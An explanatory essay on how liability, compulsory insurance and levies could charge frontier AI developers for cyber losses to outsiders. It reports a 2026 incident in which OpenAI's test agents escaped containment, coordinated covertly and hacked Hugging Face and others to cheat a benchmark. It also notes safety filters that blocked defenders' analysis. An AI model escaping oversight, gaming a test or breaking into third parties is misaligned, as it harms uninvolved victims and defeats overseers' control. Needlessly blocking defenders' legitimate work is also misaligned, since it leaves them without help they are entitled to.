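# Insurance mandates, levies and liability for the cyber harms of frontier AI

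## The cyber costs that frontier AI places on others

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can now break into computers, either at a person's direction or on their own. Most of the resulting loss falls on people who neither built nor bought the model. Liability rules, compulsory insurance and levies are the main ways a government could shift that loss to frontier developers, the companies that train these models. The fullest public record of such a loss is from a July 2026 security test, during which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

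### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI models can exploit vulnerable software, without some of its usual safeguards so that it could measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an unknown attacker. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

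About 1,200 AI agents (an agent here is one running copy of a model, working on its own task) exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Published figures for the number of agents involved vary between these two. Both come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which the evaluation group METR and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Both are approximate because the investigators' data missed a small part of the activity.

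Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. Some users' accounts were also hijacked, the first of them in May, nearly two months before the main breach, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). In updates to its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that four accounts on four other services were also affected. The agents also used systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing for AI work.

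The list grew once OpenAI began to search its old records. In June, one of its agents had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare portal while looking for statistics on drug spending, and had reached files that were not public. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations, though *50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026) reports the company's caution that a warning does not by itself confirm a breach. Some of the harm was so small that nobody is likely to bill OpenAI for it. For example, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, which they had turned into a message board, and Fortune (2026) reports that the site's moderators had to start deleting the pages.

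Most of these costs are unknown. The best figure is for OpenAI's own review of some 50 petabytes of records, which Antipov puts at more than $500,000 a day. The review had been running for about a month by early October, so at that rate it had cost roughly $15 million. Hugging Face's disclosure lists the clean-up work but not its cost. This makes it hard to set a charge equal to the victims' losses, because the only cost on record is the injurer's.

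Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. The $100 million does not measure the loss. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Four days later the computing power was still in doubt, and Delangue told CNN that a company of about 200 people did not necessarily have "the legal resources or the will" to go to court. In *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) took this as a hint that the company was too small for a legal fight. That reading is now out of date, because Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging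 Face For $12.9B*. OpenAI offered help with the forensic work and access to its restricted cyber-defence programme, and a public interest law group has since sued OpenAI. But as far as is publicly known, each party has paid its own costs.

Hugging Face was lucky to learn who had attacked it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy property worth over $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, so neither law required OpenAI to disclose it. A victim that does not know whose model did the damage cannot seek compensation from the company responsible.

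### Four routes from a model to a loss

A developer's own model attacking a stranger is only one way frontier AI causes cyber losses, and probably the easiest for a liability scheme to handle. For each way, the scheme's designer needs to know who bears the loss and who could have prevented it most cheaply, because a charge leads to the most prevention when it falls on the second party.

When a developer's own models attack a third party, the third party bears the loss, although the developer can usually prevent the attack at the lowest cost because it chooses the test, the safeguards and the environment. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the chances OpenAI had to intervene. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet against the rules. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised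 that the run did not have to stop. A more serious alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that talk of "rogue" agents hides ordinary management failures. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp what the agents had already been doing. Both accounts have much the same implication for who should bear the cost, because only OpenAI could have passed warnings between its teams. Anthropic also found three unrelated cases when it reviewed its own records after the breach (Fortune, August 2026).

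The victims could also have taken some easy precautions. Hugging Face had flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets, which it has since fixed. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the Modal customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Closing it would have taken little effort. But the agents were looking for any way in, and a potential victim who closes a gap protects only itself. The developer can protect every potential victim at once by containing the test.

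Misuse of a hosted model is different because a criminal directly causes the loss. A hosted model runs on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. If an attacker uses one to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. The attacker could have avoided the loss at no cost, but attackers are often beyond the reach of courts or unable to pay. That leaves the developer, which can screen requests and close accounts, as the party that can prevent the loss at the next lowest cost. The security of customers' accounts also matters. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page includes a 2024 case in which thieves reportedly used stolen cloud credentials to run hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude, costing the victims as much as $100,000 a day.

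Screening can also harm outsiders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The right amount of screening is therefore less than the maximum. A scheme that punished every misuse heavily but ignored the defenders blocked by filters would lead developers to screen too much.

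Hugging Face eventually did the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. When attackers use downloadable or stolen weights, the victim again bears the loss, but the developer's chance to prevent it comes earlier, when it decides whether to publish the weights or how well to guard them. After that, prevention is up to the defenders. Cheap open models contributed to the wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, and OpenAI expects such models to soon match the abilities behind the July incident.

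Tracing an attack of this kind to a developer is hard. Hugging Face has unusual expertise in these models, but in its first disclosure it said it could not tell whether a hosted model with broken safeguards or an open-weight model was behind the intrusion. Open weights also helped with the defence, so a charge on publishing them would tax a benefit to third parties along with the harm.

The remaining route is a flaw in an AI product that exposes its own customers. The nearest example is a mild one, a security incident at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI. It may have affected some people who had sent in ChatGPT help tickets or logged in to OpenAI's developer platform, though OpenAI says no passwords, keys or payment details got out. The customers bear the loss, while the seller can normally prevent it at the lowest cost because it picks the suppliers and writes the software. But customers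 have a contract and can leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues on these grounds that markets already partly substitute for liability when accidents harm a product's buyers, but do so much less when the victims are strangers. (Trout works for an AI underwriting company and so has a professional interest in the subject, but this point is standard economics.) Most of the case for new charges therefore rests on attacks against people who are not customers.

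### Externalities and Pigou's charge

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity places on people who are not party to it and are not paid for bearing it. Weil (2024) applies the idea to AI in *The limits of liability*, arguing that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable models, while third parties who had no say carry most of the risk. Internalising the cost means making the developer bear it, so that the developer takes it into account when deciding what to build and how carefully.

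OpenAI bore some of the July losses itself from the start. It paid for its own review, delayed training runs and was criticized in the press. These losses may be large, and they give OpenAI a reason to be more careful. But they depend on how much attention an incident draws and how many records the company must search, which have little to do with how much the victims lost. A breach that ruined a small clinic but got no press coverage might cost the developer almost nothing.

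Since nobody knows in advance which attacks will happen, a charge has to start from the expected yearly loss, which is the probability of each possible loss in a year times its size, added together. If a developer's models have a 10% yearly chance of causing a $5 million breach and a 1% chance of causing a $400 million one, the smaller breach contributes $500,000 to the expected loss and the larger one $4 million, for a total of $4.5 million. The larger breach would account for nearly nine tenths of the charge, even though most years would pass with no loss.

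A developer can lower its expected loss by taking more care or by doing less. In Trout's driving example, the care level is how cautiously a person drives each mile, and the activity level is how many miles they drive. For a frontier developer, care includes isolating a test properly and stopping it when an alarm goes off. Activity is how many such tests it runs, or how many people it gives access to a model that can hack. The efficient level of care is the point where one more dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. Beyond that point, precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, so even an ideal scheme would not prevent every attack.

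The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic remedy for an externality in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is to charge the party causing it an amount equal to the harm it does to others. Suppose each run of a security test places an expected loss of $10,000 on outsiders. If the developer is charged $10,000 a run, it will drop the runs that are worth less than that to it. Now suppose better isolation would cut the expected loss to $2,000 a run. If the charge also falls to $2,000, the developer will pay up to $8,000 a run for the isolation. A flat charge of $10,000 could still reduce the number of runs, but it would give the developer no reason to pay for isolation, so the charge must vary with the risk to affect how much care the developer takes.

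Ronald Coase objected in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that a harm takes two parties, and that the one who causes it is not always the one who can avoid it more cheaply. The Modal customer's open service is an example. Coase also pointed out that where bargaining is easy, the parties can settle the matter themselves, as Delangue tried to do. That is unlikely to work for more than 100 organisations, many of which may not know whether they have lost anything. Pigou's charge need not be paid to the victims, and if the state keeps the money, they still have every reason to protect their own systems. Full compensation weakens that reason, though it is fairer to them.

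### Firms that cannot pay, and firms that need not care

Damages have a ceiling, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it has assets to pay. Let p be the probability of a loss, L the size of the loss and A the firm's assets. The firm's expected payment is then

p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two. The expected loss to everyone else is p × L. Whenever L is larger than A, the firm has no financial reason to count the difference.

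Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. A safeguard that halves the probability for $30 million a year would be well worth buying, because it would cut the expected loss by $50 million a year. But the developer will not buy it, because its own expected payments would fall by only $10 million. It would need more than $6 billion at stake before the safeguard paid for itself. Hope of a government bailout weakens incentives in a similar way, as Trout notes, because a firm that expects one also ignores losses above some point.

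Insurance can supply the money that a developer lacks to pay for the harm it causes. An insurer that covers the whole $10 billion must collect at least $100 million a year in premiums to break even, which is the full expected loss. No developer in this position would buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $100 million to remove a liability that costs it $20 million. This is the basic argument for making the insurance compulsory.

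Cover alone does nothing for safety, however, and can reduce it. If the insurer pays for everything, the developer saves nothing on claims by installing the safeguard. This is called moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. In the example, the problem goes away if the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place and cuts the premium to $50 million when it is, because the developer then spends $30 million to save $50 million. Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the policyholder, inspect its practices, or refuse cover to a firm that will not meet their conditions. Trout's survey of the literature describes cases of insurers spreading better safety practices, but also of insurers underpricing risk to win business and rewarding box-checking. Whether insurance makes an industry safer depends on which of these happens, so the premium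 in a mandate matters at least as much as the cover.

### Charging through liability, insurance or a levy

Liability charges the developer after harm occurs, once a victim has brought a claim and shown whatever the law requires. Insurance turns that uncertain liability into a yearly premium. A levy is a compulsory charge per unit of activity, which the developer owes even if no harm occurs and no one is found at fault. It can therefore charge developers for losses that nobody sues over, such as the moderators' work on the German wiki, but someone has to estimate the harm in advance.

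An insurance mandate covers only costs for which the developer is already liable, because a liability insurer pays what its policyholder legally owes and prices the policy accordingly. Weil gives an example of a harm that would not be covered, in which a developer publishes details of its model, rivals catch up, and the whole field becomes less cautious. That chain of causes is too long for a court to follow. Some attacks with downloaded weights may raise the same difficulty. The insurer also pays nothing to victims who never file a claim.

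If the courts would hold the developer with $2 billion in assets responsible for only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, a law requiring it to carry $10 billion of cover would change almost nothing. The insurer would expect to pay out 1% of $1 billion, so the premium would be about $10 million plus expenses. The victims would still bear the other $9 billion, and the developer could have paid the $1 billion from its own assets.

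## Estimating how much a developer should be charged

A regulator setting a levy and an insurer setting a premium both start from the expected yearly loss to outsiders. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the scenarios in which the developer's models could cause outsiders a cyber loss.
2. Estimate how many times a year each scenario happens.
3. Estimate the average loss each time.
4. Multiply by the attributable share, which is the part of the loss that would not have happened without the developer's model.
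5. Add up the results.

A hypothetical developer faces two scenarios, with all figures invented. In the frequent one, criminals use its hosted model in 200 successful attacks a year, each costing the victim $1 million, and 80% of that loss would have happened without the model. In the rare one, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that spreads through thousands of companies and costs $10 billion, and half of that loss would have happened without the model.

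| Hypothetical scenario | Times a year | Loss each time | Attributable share | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent harm | 200 | $1 million | 20% | $40 million |
| Rare harm | 0.01 | $10 billion | 50% | $50 million |
| Total | | | | $90 million |

More than half of the total comes from an attack that would happen about once a century.

A real list would be much longer and would take some judgment to draw up. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or near-duplicates, and those where AI would hardly help. That left nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. All nine involve misuse, so a regulator would have to add attacks by a developer's own models, like the one on Hugging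 Face.

Overlapping scenarios make the total too high. One of the nine scenarios concerns criminals who steal passwords and sell them, and most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords in a ransomware attack. If ransomware is also a separate scenario, the same loss can be counted twice. Missing scenarios make the total too low, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine narrow scenarios do not cover all global cyber risk.

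### The attributable share

Attackers who lost access to one model would not give up. They would switch to the next-best tool, so the attributable share has to be measured against what they would have done with that:

attributable share = (loss with the developer's model − loss with the next-best tool) ÷ loss with the developer's model

Suppose a gang causes $100 million of damage with a developer's hosted model. It would have caused $80 million with the best downloadable model and $50 million with no AI. AI in general is responsible for half of the damage, but this developer's share is only 20%. If someone publishes a better downloadable model, with which the gang could have caused $95 million, the share drops to 5%, even though the developer has changed nothing and the victims have lost just as much. For the hypothetical developer, the same drop would cut the frequent harm from $40 million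 to $10 million a year.

The smaller charge gives this developer the right incentive, because tightening access to its model would now spare victims only $5 million. But if several companies host about equally capable models, each model is the next-best tool for users of the others, so each company's share is close to zero, even though losses might fall a lot if they all tightened access together. A regulator could instead calculate one share for the whole group, by comparison with the best tool outside it, and divide the bill by usage. The drawback is that each developer would then pay for some harm that it could not have prevented alone.

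None of this matters much when a developer's own model attacks someone during a test. Nobody else was going to break into Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark, so OpenAI's share of that loss is close to 100%.

For misuse, the best recent evidence is from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, which in November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used agent software originally written for authorised security testing, and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. If a developer offers its model only as a hosted service, an attack run on an open model adds nothing to its charge, and the ready supply of open models lowers its share of responsibility for other attacks. Resold access,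 however, may well be to the developer's own model, through accounts it could have closed, and that would raise its charge. The NCSC did not say what proportion of the attacks used each source.

The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no new capability. This does not make the attributable share zero, because the tools work faster than people, search more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, so an attacker can hit many more targets in a year. A regulator who asked only whether a human could have carried out a given attack would overlook the attacks that no human would have had time for.

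Nearly everything the NCSC saw was preventable with ordinary good security practice. That does not reduce the attributable share either, at least as defined here, because such a loss needed both the model and the victim's unpatched server. Shares worked out this way for different parties can therefore add up to more than 100%, and a scheme that also holds careless victims responsible has to divide the loss by some other rule. (What a victim must prove about causation in court is a separate matter.)

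### What the official figures measure

The FBI publishes the best-known figures for cybercrime losses, based on complaints from victims. The total for 2025 was $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of that, leaving about $3.2 billion for everything else, including the break-ins and extortion where a model's hacking ability matters most.

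Complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Most of the growth in losses came from this 17% increase in complaints, and the rest from larger losses per complaint. The average loss per complaint was about $20,700. The FBI's average covers every kind of complaint, from phishing to investment scams, so a regulator could not use it as the loss per incident for the hypothetical developer, whose victims are companies losing $1 million each.

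The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in this report. Victims mentioned AI in more than 22,000 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In these scams, AI mostly helps deceive people rather than break into computers.

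The $893 million could be too high or too low as an estimate of the loss due to AI. It includes money that the scammers would have stolen without AI, but it leaves out cases where the victim never noticed the AI or never complained. The FBI says the figure may be an understatement. The figure also covers every AI tool, so it doesn't show any single developer's share.

Official figures are also slow to appear. The FBI published its 2025 totals in April 2026, months before attacks rose in the autumn. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as late as September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Attacks had risen by November, but the NCSC did not quantify the rise, so anyone updating the frequency in step 2 would have to guess its size.

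### Catastrophe scenarios

Nobody can use complaint data to estimate the losses from an attack on the scale of $10 billion. Insurers have the same problem, since one attack could hit thousands of their customers at once, so they write detailed scenarios of hypothetical disasters and estimate the losses from each. In 2017 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, put the average economic loss from an extreme hack of a cloud provider at about $53 billion, with a range from about $15 billion to $121 billion. In a 2023 scenario, it estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns of damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed.

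The hypothetical developer's $10 billion is modest by comparison. It is about what the White House estimated as the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017.

Scenarios like these are much more useful for step 3 than for step 2. An analyst can trace what would happen if a cloud provider went down for three days, but too few such outages have occurred to estimate how often to expect one. The losses also include output lost across the whole economy, much of which no victim could claim from anyone. The Lloyd's figures cover cyberattacks in general, so the attributable share has to be estimated from other sources.

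### Models built on expert estimates

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to fill these gaps by breaking each attack into parts and asking experts about each part. Their most detailed example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copy the company's data, encrypt it, and demand payment. In a world without useful AI, the yearly loss from this one type of attack is

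10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

which works out at about 128 successful attacks a year. The $0.8 million is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for the ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. These numbers are fairly close to the hypothetical developer's 200 incidents at $1 million, though they describe all such attacks without AI and not one developer's users.

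The inputs are uncertain. To get to 10 gangs, the team started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers and assumed that 200 of them had the right size and skill. They then narrowed these to groups that target companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. Their low estimate was 1 gang and their high estimate was 40.

The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step that can fail, such as a 60% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of running malicious code once inside. Small changes to every step therefore compound. If AI made each step a tenth more likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise 2.4 times, to about 15%. Likewise, if the experts overestimated each probability by a tenth, their overall estimate would be 2.4 times too high.

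To account for AI, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. This took so much work that the team did it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

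With AI as it stood in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for that scenario ran from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. Their most likely value was $103 million. Subtracting the $102 million estimate without AI from this value would not show the effect of AI, because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is well above its peak.

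The human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Part of the decrease seems to be an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled down the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and a regulator would find it hard to defend a charge based on them today.

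The method itself is more promising. Murray and colleagues compare AI with no AI, which is the wrong comparison for charging one developer. But they tie each input to benchmark scores, so a regulator could estimate the loss once with the developer's model and once with the best downloadable model. The difference between the two losses, divided by the loss with the developer's model, is the share attributable to that model.

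They also assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), made the same simplification by estimating only how likely an attack was to succeed once the attacker had access. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A charge must include this factor, because otherwise a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as one with none.

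Such estimates also go out of date quickly. The strongest models in the October 2025 calculation completed 55% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark and 12.5% on the other. By 1 December 2026, two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from customers of Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. *Long accused of abetting crypto crimes, Binance has now become a victim* (Condon, 2026) reported a possible North Korean link the next day, and the FBI has since blamed North Korea. The theft was the largest in crypto on record and AI played some part, so it is an obvious test for the attributable share.

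Binance traced the theft to a campaign lasting months. A tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Fake job offers and tampered downloads are old methods, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that the AI tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

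Even the size of the loss has to be estimated. Binance valued the affected assets at $6.34 billion but said that $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026). If Binance recovers all of that, the loss is about $3.5 billion. Binance had also replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, but this only moves the loss from its customers to Binance and should not reduce anyone's charge.

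Suppose a frontier developer supplied the model behind the hijacked tool. Its share of the loss depends on whether the theft would have succeeded without the tool, which nobody can observe. A patient group that had already spent months on the job might well have found another way to reach the same engineers. If there was a 10% chance that the theft would otherwise have failed, the developer's share is about $350 million, and if the chance was 50%, it is about $1.75 billion. Each percentage point adds $35 million, nearly as much as the hypothetical developer's frequent harm for a year. Two competent experts could easily differ by 20 points, or $700 million.

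A rule that charged for any incident involving AI would make the developer pay for the whole loss, while a rule that required AI to be the main cause would make it pay nothing. I would not trust either rule in a case like this one. A designer who wants to use the attributable share has to accept a rough percentage from an expert panel, and should probably decide how the panel will choose that percentage before the next large theft.

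### Why the average is unstable

Before October 2026, the largest crypto theft was $1.4 billion. The Binance theft was about four and a half times as large, so an estimate of the worst case based on past thefts would have been far too low. Losses of this kind are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous events make up a large part of the total, so the average depends mostly on events that are missing from the data.

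The average loss can be hard to estimate from past incidents, as a Pareto distribution, a common model for cyber losses, shows. In this model, the chance that a loss is larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α controls how quickly large losses become rare. When α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). If m is $1 million, the average is $6 million when α is 1.2 and $11 million when α is 1.1. In 200 incidents, one would expect about 0.8 losses above $100 million with an α of 1.2 and about 1.3 with an α of 1.1. Someone looking at a year of incidents could hardly tell which α was right, although one average is nearly double the other. When α is 1 or below, the model's average is infinite, and in practice the average is limited only by how much there is to lose.

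The hypothetical developer's charge has the same weakness, because nobody knows the yearly chance of the $10 billion attack:

| Yearly chance of the rare attack (hypothetical) | Rare harm | Frequent harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $40 million | $45 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| 5% | $250 million | $40 million | $290 million |

Waiting for more data would not soon settle how likely the attack is each year. If the true chance is 0.1% a year, the developer has a 99% probability of getting through ten years without the attack. If it is 5%, that probability is still 60%. Ten years without the attack are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely under the lowest figure as under the highest, which is weak evidence for choosing between charges of $45 million and $290 million.

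Murray and colleagues have a related worry about their method. They asked experts for averages and the uncertainty around them, but people are bad at factoring extreme events into an average in their heads. The researchers suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of a loss above some threshold to an expected loss. Keeping the two kinds of harm apart would also let a regulator correct the $40 million every year as incidents come in, and make it clear to everyone that the $50 million will remain a judgment for a long time.

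### Benefits to defenders

The models that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders find and fix them. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The head of the NCSC credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. If some of those repairs prevent attacks on third parties, a developer could fairly ask for a deduction from its charge.

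The NCSC expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. So the benefit to defenders probably does not cancel the harm for now, but it could still be large. Estimates that leave it out, such as those of Murray and colleagues, will tend to be too high.

Most of the benefit should not be deducted from the charge, however, because the developer has already been paid for it. A bank that uses a model to check its own code pays for the model and gets the protection. Only benefits to people who did not pay are a positive externality, the counterpart of the harm. Repairing a flaw in Linux, for example, protects everyone who runs the software.

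A developer should also get no credit for blocking attacks that its own model made possible. Those attacks never succeeded, so the 200 incidents already exclude them, and deducting them would count the benefit twice.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's model prevents $30 million of other losses a year, of which $20 million would have fallen on paying customers and $10 million on everyone else. Only the $10 million is subtracted from the $90 million of harm to outsiders, which leaves a net harm of $80 million. If the money is meant to compensate victims, the scheme still needs the full $90 million, because a patch that protected someone else does not help a hospital whose records were stolen. It would be simpler to charge the $90 million and pay the developer a separate $10 million for defensive work that others can use. The developer's net payment is still $80 million, and the regulator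 can check the evidence for the benefit without revisiting the estimate of the harm.

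## What developers can be made to pay under present law

Under present American law, the hypothetical developer might have to pay very little of the expected $90 million a year in cyber losses that it causes outsiders. A victim would normally sue for negligence, which makes the developer liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The victim would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. Most of this is state law, so the examples here come mainly from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

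### Duty

Courts generally require reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage to others. A developer that runs hacking tests without the usual safeguards creates such a risk itself, so courts are most likely to find a duty of care when its own models attack someone. A developer that sells a flawed product also has some obligation to its customers, although the contract may limit it.

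Developers are harder to hold liable for misuse of a hosted model, because people ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from criminals unless they have made the crime more likely. A hospital that was attacked would argue that the developer did so by supplying a tool that can hack, and the developer would answer that it offers a general service to everyone. A similar argument succeeded in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the terrorists' organisation had used their platforms. But the Court was applying a federal anti-terrorism statute, and a model may write the attacker's code, whereas Twitter did not write the terrorists' posts.

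Old cases about stolen cars may be the nearest guide for stolen weights. In California, a driver who leaves the keys in a car is usually not liable to people whom a thief runs over. But in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), the state's Supreme Court made an exception for a heavy truck that its driver had left unlocked overnight, with the keys inside, in an area where theft was likely. A frontier model seems closer to the truck than to an ordinary car. A developer that publishes its weights gives others access deliberately, which helps a victim show that the developer owed a duty of care but does little to help prove causation.

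### Breach

Hugging Face would have a strong case on breach, since OpenAI resumed testing two days after a serious alert. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and found one still running on 29 July. They want investigators to start from management decisions like these, because if the inquiry is about why the models misbehaved, a developer can reply that nobody could have foreseen it.

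OpenAI's public answer is that "every major AI lab" has found the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This would be a weak legal defence, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to warn them of a storm, even though few other owners supplied radios.

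It is unclear what reasonable care requires of developers in misuse cases. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful AI companies have to be. A developer that blocks 99% of malicious requests might be careful or careless, depending on the burden of blocking more, including the burden on defenders whose work the filters stop. The victim would also need the developer's internal records, which it could normally demand only after filing suit.

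### Causation

The victim must show that reasonable care by the developer would probably have prevented the loss. This is usually easy to show when a developer's own model attacks a stranger. When someone misuses a model, this requirement could eliminate almost everything the developer would otherwise have to pay.

Suppose the 20% attributable share in the frequent scenario means that 40 of the 200 attacks would have failed without the model, and that nobody can tell which 40. Civil courts require each victim to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Each can show only a 20% chance that the attack would have failed without the model, so all 200 lose and the developer pays nothing towards the $40 million of harm the model caused. If the share were 60%, all 200 could prove causation, and the developer would owe $200 million for $120 million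 of harm.

The rare attack falls right at the threshold for liability. If there is a 50% chance that the whole attack would have happened without the model, the developer owes nothing, but at 49% it could owe the full $10 billion. (If the attack would certainly have happened but on half the scale, a court might instead divide the loss.) These figures overstate the victims' case because they only compare having the model with not having it. A victim must also prove that reasonable screening would have stopped the gang from using it.

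Open weights make this worse, since several similar models are free to download and the victim may not know which one the attacker used. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that a victim may never learn whether AI had any role. California's Supreme Court faced a related problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. Courts have seldom extended the idea, partly because it suits products that are all equally dangerous. It would fit AI models poorly because some are more dangerous than others.

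A victim suing a developer must also deal with the fact that a criminal carried out the attack. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between a careless act and a loss, but generally not if the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A developer's own safety publications may be the victim's best evidence that the crime was foreseeable. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would make it harder for the company to argue that one was unforeseeable.

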